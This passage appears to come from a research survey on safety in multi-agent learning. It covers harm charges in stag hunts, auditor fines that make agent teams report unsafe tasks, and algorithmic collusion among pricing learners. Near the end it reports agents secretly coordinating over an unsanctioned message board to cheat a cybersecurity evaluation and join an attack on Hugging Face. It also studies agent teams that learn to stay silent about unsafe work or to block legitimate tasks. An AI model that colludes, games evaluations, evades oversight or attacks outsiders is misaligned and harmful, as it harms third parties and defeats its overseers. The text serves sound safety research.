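Now let the developer subtract s from each agent's reward whenever both hunt. This lowers h from 2 to 2 − s, and the critical belief becomes

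p* = 3/(4 − s).

A charge of s = 0.5 raises p* from 0.75 to 0.86. Fewer starting points then lead to the harmful joint hunt, but agents that reach it still have no reason to stop. Once s is above 1, an agent does better with the hare even if its partner hunts, so the joint hunt is no longer an equilibrium. The charge must therefore exceed what each agent gains from the joint hunt over the hare, but it doesn't have to match the harm.

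Prosocial rewards don't solve this problem, because they count only the other player's payoff, so they make the joint hunt more likely whether or not it harms anyone else. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) proposes a training objective with separate penalties for these harms. One penalty grows the more often the agent joins in harmful coordination when its partner is willing, and another covers harm to outsiders that isn't reflected in the agent's own payoff. Both require the developer to specify in advance what counts as harm.

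### A safe outcome that a silent team does not learn

Even when the rewards do reflect the harm, agents may not learn the safe outcome. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies a team of agents that can stop unsafe tasks by reporting them. Each task has k witnesses and goes ahead only if all of them stay silent. The team earns a shared reward for every completed task, safe or not, so the whole team loses reward when an agent reports an unsafe task. To counter this, an auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe tasks, with the fines deducted from the shared reward.

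Let B be the total reward for completing all the unsafe tasks, and let D be the total expected cost of silence when every agent is silent. D consists mainly of fines, and Casheekar and Tangirala call it deterrence. Suppose that all the agents share one policy, which stays silent with probability p, and that each draws its action independently. All k witnesses of a task are then silent with probability p^k, and the expected cost of silence is Dp. The team's expected reward is therefore

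J(p) = Bp^k − Dp.

If everyone reports, the team earns J(0) = 0. If everyone is silent, it earns J(1) = B − D. Reporting is therefore the best policy whenever D is above B. But a learner that follows the gradient responds to the slope of J at its current policy, and at universal silence the slope is

J′(1) = kB − D.

If D is below kB, this slope is positive, so a small move towards reporting lowers the team's reward. When D is between B and kB, the team's reward therefore has a local maximum where every agent stays silent, even though the reward would be higher if every agent reported.

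A single task with four witnesses shows where the factor k comes from. Suppose the task is worth 1 and the team loses 0.375 on average for each silent witness, so B = 1 and D = 1.5.

| Witnesses that report | Reward for the task | Cost of silence | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.125 | −1.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

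The first report loses the team the whole reward for the task but saves only one agent's share of the fines. Every later report saves 0.375 and loses nothing. When all four witnesses almost always stay silent, any witness that reports is almost certain to be the first, so the lost reward enters the gradient four times, once for each witness, although it enters a comparison of universal silence with universal reporting only once.

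Setting the slope of J to zero gives the boundary between the two basins:

p = (D/(kB))^(1/(k − 1)).

With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, this threshold is the cube root of 0.375, or about 0.72. A team that is silent less than 72% of the time learns to report, and one that is silent more often learns to stay silent. If a team moved from universal silence to universal reporting, its expected reward would have to fall from −0.5 to −0.81 before rising to 0.

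This game is easy by the standards of the earlier sections. Casheekar and Tangirala show that the boundary is above one half whenever D is above B, so a team that starts at even odds learns to report. With two witnesses and the same B and D, reporting is the better choice if the other witness reports more than a quarter of the time, so reporting is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The only difficulty is the starting point, because the team learned to be silent before the audits began.

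### Why separate policies need less deterrence

If all four witnesses in the example share one policy, the auditor needs total deterrence above 4 to make the slope at universal silence negative. It doesn't matter which witnesses the auditor checks, because every fine acts on the same probability p.

If each witness has its own policy, the auditor can concentrate its deterrence on one of them. If the deterrence against that witness's silence is above 1, the witness learns to report regardless of what the others do. Its reports stop the task, so the others no longer gain anything by staying silent, and any small deterrence is enough to make them report too. The total deterrence therefore has to be only slightly above 1.

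Separate policies don't help if the auditor spreads its checks evenly. With a total of 1.5, each witness again loses 0.375 by staying silent, less than the 1 the team would lose if that witness reported, so silence remains a local maximum, as under the shared policy.

Casheekar and Tangirala turn this reasoning into a test for any division of the agents into groups that share a policy. The test removes a group if its deterrence exceeds the most it could still earn by staying silent, along with every task that group witnesses, then repeats the calculation for the remaining groups. If every group can be removed, exact gradient updates lead to universal reporting from any starting point where no group is completely certain of its action. Except in borderline cases, a team that starts close enough to silence reaches universal reporting only if it passes the test. The deterrence required lies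 between B and kB, and in one symmetric family of games a fully shared policy requires exactly k times as much as separate policies for the k witnesses.

### What PPO agents learned

Casheekar and Tangirala then trained neural networks with PPO on 24 patterns of tasks and witnesses, each with 64 agents, 128 tasks and either four or eight witnesses per task. The networks had already learned to stay silent and reported only about once in 80,000 decisions. Half the situations contained unsafe tasks and the rest legitimate ones, so a team that reported everything would also fail. A run counted as a recovery if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate tasks went ahead.

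Each arrangement in this table had the same audit budget and 48 runs. Unless the table says otherwise, the auditor placed its checks to suit separate networks for each task's witnesses.

| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks completed | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's witnesses in different networks | 51.20% | 9 |
| Networks of the same sizes, agents shuffled among them | 84.79% | 0 |
| One network per agent | 71.33% | 0 |
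| Each task's witnesses in different networks, equal audits for all agents | 99.95% | 0 |
| One network for all agents | 99.99% | 0 |
| One network for all agents, one random draw for the whole team | under 0.01% | 48 |

Separating the witnesses reduced unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points compared with shuffled groups, with a 95% interval of 21 to 45 points. But part of this reduction came from audits designed for the separated groups. When the shuffled groups also had audits designed for them, the difference fell to 26 points. Doubling both budgets as well reduced it to about 5 points, with an interval that included zero.

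Where the auditor placed its checks mattered at least as much as the grouping. On 24 new patterns, all with separated witnesses, 57% of unsafe tasks were completed under audits that passed the test, compared with almost 100% under uniform audits with the same budget. Giving every agent its own network worked less well than grouping because the auditor left 40 to 51 of the 64 agents unchecked, and an unchecked agent can still learn to report if it shares a network with checked agents.

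All 48 runs with separated witnesses had audits that guarantee recovery under exact updates, but only 9 recovered. PPO learns from sampled actions, so a team that almost never reports gives it almost no examples of reporting to learn from. With the typical starting network, a batch of training data had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task. In a subset of 24 runs, training for four times as long raised the number of recoveries from 8 to 14.

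The arrangement with one shared random draw succeeded every time. The agents all report or all stay silent, so none has to report alone, and a task goes ahead with probability p instead of p^k. The expected reward is then (B − D)p, which always falls as p rises if D is greater than B. The shared draw also changes how PPO explores and scales its updates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the simpler reward. Agents that cannot communicate could use this method only if they shared a random signal, which a strict reading of "without communication" excludes.

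Another remedy is to fine the team for the harm rather than for silence. Casheekar and Tangirala consider one task worth 1, with two witnesses who each stay silent with probability p and a total expected fine of 1.5. If the auditor fines silence, the team's reward is p² − 1.5p, and a team that starts out silent more than 75% of the time learns to stay silent. If the auditor imposes the same total fine only when the unsafe task goes ahead, the reward is p² − 1.5p² = −0.5p². A single report now avoids the whole fine, so the team learns to report from any starting point. The same algebra holds for one task with any number of witnesses. Casheekar and Tangirala caution that their example doesn't cover several tasks, other costs of silence or neural networks.

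### Reporting too much

Reporting is the safe outcome only when the task is unsafe. The agents in these experiments also received a fixed penalty for silence in every situation, equal in total to half of B. If all the other witnesses to a legitimate task report it, an agent that stays silent takes this penalty and gains nothing. Universal reporting is therefore a local maximum for legitimate tasks, just as universal silence can be for unsafe ones.

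With eight witnesses per task, full rewards and a fully shared policy, a team learns to let legitimate tasks proceed only if its initial probability of staying silent is above about 0.67. A team that started at even odds would therefore learn to stop legitimate work as well as unsafe work. Casheekar and Tangirala saw a related failure when they reset the networks to be silent 75% of the time. In each of five arrangements, at least 31 of 36 runs with eight witnesses per task ended with fewer than 90% of legitimate tasks completed, compared with at most 5 of 36 runs with four witnesses. Starting a team nearer to reporting so that it learns to stop unsafe work can thus also lead it to stop legitimate work.

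The auditor's job is also probably easier in the experiments than it would be in practice, because the auditor knows which situations are unsafe and, in most runs, exactly which agents witness each task. When Casheekar and Tangirala gave it the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, unsafe completions among separated witnesses rose from 51% to 66%.

### An outcome that is good for the learners and bad for others

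In the reporting game, the auditor makes the safe outcome pay best, but the agents have trouble reaching it. In a market, the learners may instead reach an outcome that pays them best at their customers' expense. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) define collusion as agents keeping their payoffs above those of the competitive equilibrium while a third party ends up worse off than under competition.

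In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms with no costs each produce 3 or 4 units, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| | Firm 2 makes 3 | Firm 2 makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 makes 3** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| **Firm 1 makes 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more by making 4 than by making 3, whatever the other firm does. If both make 3 instead of 4, each firm gains 2, but the price rises from 4 to 6. The buyers' surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, falls from 32 to 18. The buyers therefore lose 14, which is more than the 4 that the firms gain together.

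As in Skyrms's example, repetition can turn this dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose a firm makes 3, but switches to 4 for two rounds whenever the other firm has overproduced. Two firms with this policy each earn 18 per round, and two that always make 4 each earn 16. If a firm with this policy faces one that always makes 4, the first averages about 15.7 and the second about 17.3. In stag hunt notation, h = 18, c = 17.3, m = 16 and g = 15.7, which gives a critical belief of one third. For firms that care about long-run averages, collusion is therefore both the payoff-dominant and risk-dominant choice between these two policies.

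### A learning rule that selects collusion

Wang and Wu study a learning rule that finds such outcomes without any instruction to maximise joint profit. Each player holds a belief about how the others behave in every situation, and the learning proceeds in long blocks of rounds with four steps:

- all players keep their policies fixed for the whole block and observe the others' actions, or noisy signals of them;
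- at the end of the block, each player may test whether its observations fit its belief;
- a player whose belief fails the test draws a new belief at random, and one whose belief passes usually keeps it but occasionally draws a new one anyway, as a form of exploration;
- each player adopts a policy that is close to the best reply to its belief, with a little randomness.

A player whose belief has passed the test explores with probability ξ^f(V). Here ξ is a small number, V is the total payoff the player expects under its belief, with later rounds counting for less, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Players that expect a higher payoff therefore explore less. In the one-round stag hunt with f(V) = V and ξ = 0.01, a player whose belief has passed explores once in 10,000 tests if it hunts the stag and once in 100 if it takes the hare.

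A single player's exploration can upset an equilibrium. Its new policy can make the other players' beliefs wrong, so they fail their tests and draw new beliefs, and the group may then settle anywhere. How easily the group leaves an equilibrium therefore depends only on the player most likely to explore there, which is the one with the lowest f(V). Wang and Wu prove that, as ξ shrinks, the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria that maximise this lowest f(V). In the running example, that outcome is the joint hunt, however large the penalty for hunting alone. Some earlier payoff-dependent exploration rules favour the largest total payoff instead.

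The choice of f can also favour one player. Suppose that one equilibrium pays player 1 3 and player 2 2, and another pays them 2 and 3. If both players use f(V) = V, the lowest value is 2 in both equilibria and the rule favours neither. If player 1 uses f(V) = V/2 while player 2 keeps f(V) = V, the lowest transformed values are 1.5 and 1, so the rule selects the equilibrium that player 1 prefers. This happens because a player that is harder to satisfy explores more, which disrupts the outcomes it likes less.

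#### When every stable outcome is collusive

Wang and Wu apply the rule to repeated Cournot competition in which all firms use the same f. They prove that learning parameters exist for which every stochastically stable outcome is collusive, meaning that even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit any firm makes in the competitive equilibrium. This holds under four main conditions:

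- some combination of outputs gives every firm more than competition does;
- the firms remember enough past rounds;
- they give enough weight to future profits;
- their signals of each other's output are accurate enough.

If the firms are identical, the rule's parameters can be set so that profits come as close as desired to the highest the firms can earn while producing equal amounts. In the two-firm example, this is the monopoly level. Producing the competitive amount in every round is still an equilibrium, but the rule doesn't lead the firms to it.

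The two-firm example shows why the proof needs memory and patience. A firm that makes 4 while the other makes 3 gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round of punishment can at most cancel the gain, so the firms need to remember at least two rounds. With two rounds, the threat of punishment deters this if δ + δ² is above 1, where δ is the weight a firm gives to the next round relative to the current one, so δ must be above about 0.62. The firms also need accurate signals to tell a deviation from noise.

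Wang and Wu also prove that a longer memory never reduces the lowest transformed value that the rule selects, with the other learning parameters fixed. A firm with a longer memory can still use any short-memory policy, so extra memory only adds to the outcomes from which the rule selects.

The theorem describes the very long-run behaviour of a demanding learning rule, so it doesn't show that ordinary pricing software will collude. As Wang and Wu acknowledge, the players need a model of the game and have to start and finish their blocks of rounds together. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with memory. Two firms with ten output levels each and a memory of four rounds have more than 100 million, even without noise.

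Simpler learners can collude too. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) discusses simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learners set prices without communicating. The Q-learners typically captured about 70% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. Sivachandran and Paleja cite some evidence from real markets, where research on German petrol stations found higher margins when two rival stations both used pricing algorithms.

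### Learners that cannot sustain a threat

Nisan and Zerah attribute the Q-learners' collusion to their foresight. A Q-learner values an action by its immediate payoff plus the future payoffs it expects. It can therefore learn that cutting its price today leads to a price war, and keep its price high to avoid one.

They prove that a large class of learners without this foresight cannot collude in the same pricing game. These learners almost never play an action if another single action has beaten it in nearly every round so far. In the two-firm example, making 4 beats making 3 in every round, so such a learner stops making 3. The class includes several standard algorithms that choose actions by their past performance, as well as versions that remember recent play, as long as they don't value an action by the later rewards it leads to.

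Sivachandran and Paleja instead change the rewards of learners that do have foresight. They subtract a penalty that grows with the difference between an agent's behaviour after its rival cooperates and its behaviour after its rival defects. A firm that produces 3 units in one case and 4 in the other incurs the full penalty, while a firm that always produces 4 incurs none. They prove that, with two players and a large enough penalty, learning cannot settle on collusion that depends on threats. In their experiments, this penalty and a second change that steers agents towards competitive play substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners.

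Both remedies target how agents cooperate, regardless of whether the cooperation causes harm. They would also prevent two agents from sustaining mutual cooperation in a harmless repeated prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat works by retaliating. They would not stop a harmful joint hunt in a one-round stag hunt, because neither action is better whatever the partner does, and two hunters need no threats to keep hunting.

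### Harmful coordination with communication

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat in a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents coordinated on harmful conduct, but they could communicate, so this is not evidence of what isolated learners do. It may not have been a stag hunt either. In the basic model in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026), each additional attacker makes waiting more attractive to the others, and public discoveries explain why so many joined at once.

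### Which design choices favour safe behaviour

Under most methods in the earlier sections, the agents' learning would not change if the harm to outsiders grew while the players' payoffs stayed the same. Optimistic updates, opponent shaping and reward randomisation all work from the players' rewards, so they make a profitable but harmful outcome easier to reach for the same reasons they help with a good one.

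| Design choice | If the best-paid outcome is safe | If the best-paid outcome harms outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration that decreases as payoffs rise | Makes it more likely | Makes it more likely |
| Rewards that include the other players' payoffs | Makes it more likely | Makes it more likely |
| Longer memory and more weight on the future | Can make it stable | Can make it stable |
| Learners without foresight, or a penalty on retaliation | Prevents it if it depends on threats | Prevents it if it depends on threats |
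| A charge for harm that exceeds each agent's gain | Leaves it unchanged | Makes it unprofitable |
| Fines for silence about harm | Leaves it unchanged | Can make reporting pay best, but a silent team may not learn to report |

Concern for the other players can even make collusion easier. If both firms in the Cournot example have α = 0.5, each values the mismatched outcomes at 17.5, the average of 15 and 20. Each firm then does better by making 3 whatever the other does. It gets 18 rather than 17.5 if the other firm also makes 3, and 17.5 rather than 16 if it doesn't. The firms restrict their output in a single round, without memory or threats, so a penalty on retaliation would not affect them. A developer who wants prosocial firms to compete would have to include the buyers' losses in the reward.

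Methods that favour any high-paying outcome become useful for safety once the rewards include the harm. Suppose agents with separate beliefs used Wang and Wu's rule, with f(V) = 1 + V, in the reporting game with one task and four witnesses. If D = 1.5, universal silence pays −0.5 and universal reporting pays 0. The transformed values are 0.5 and 1, so the rule selects reporting even if the team starts out silent. If D = 0.9, silence pays 0.1 and reporting still pays 0. The transformed values are then 1.1 and 1, so the rule selects silence.
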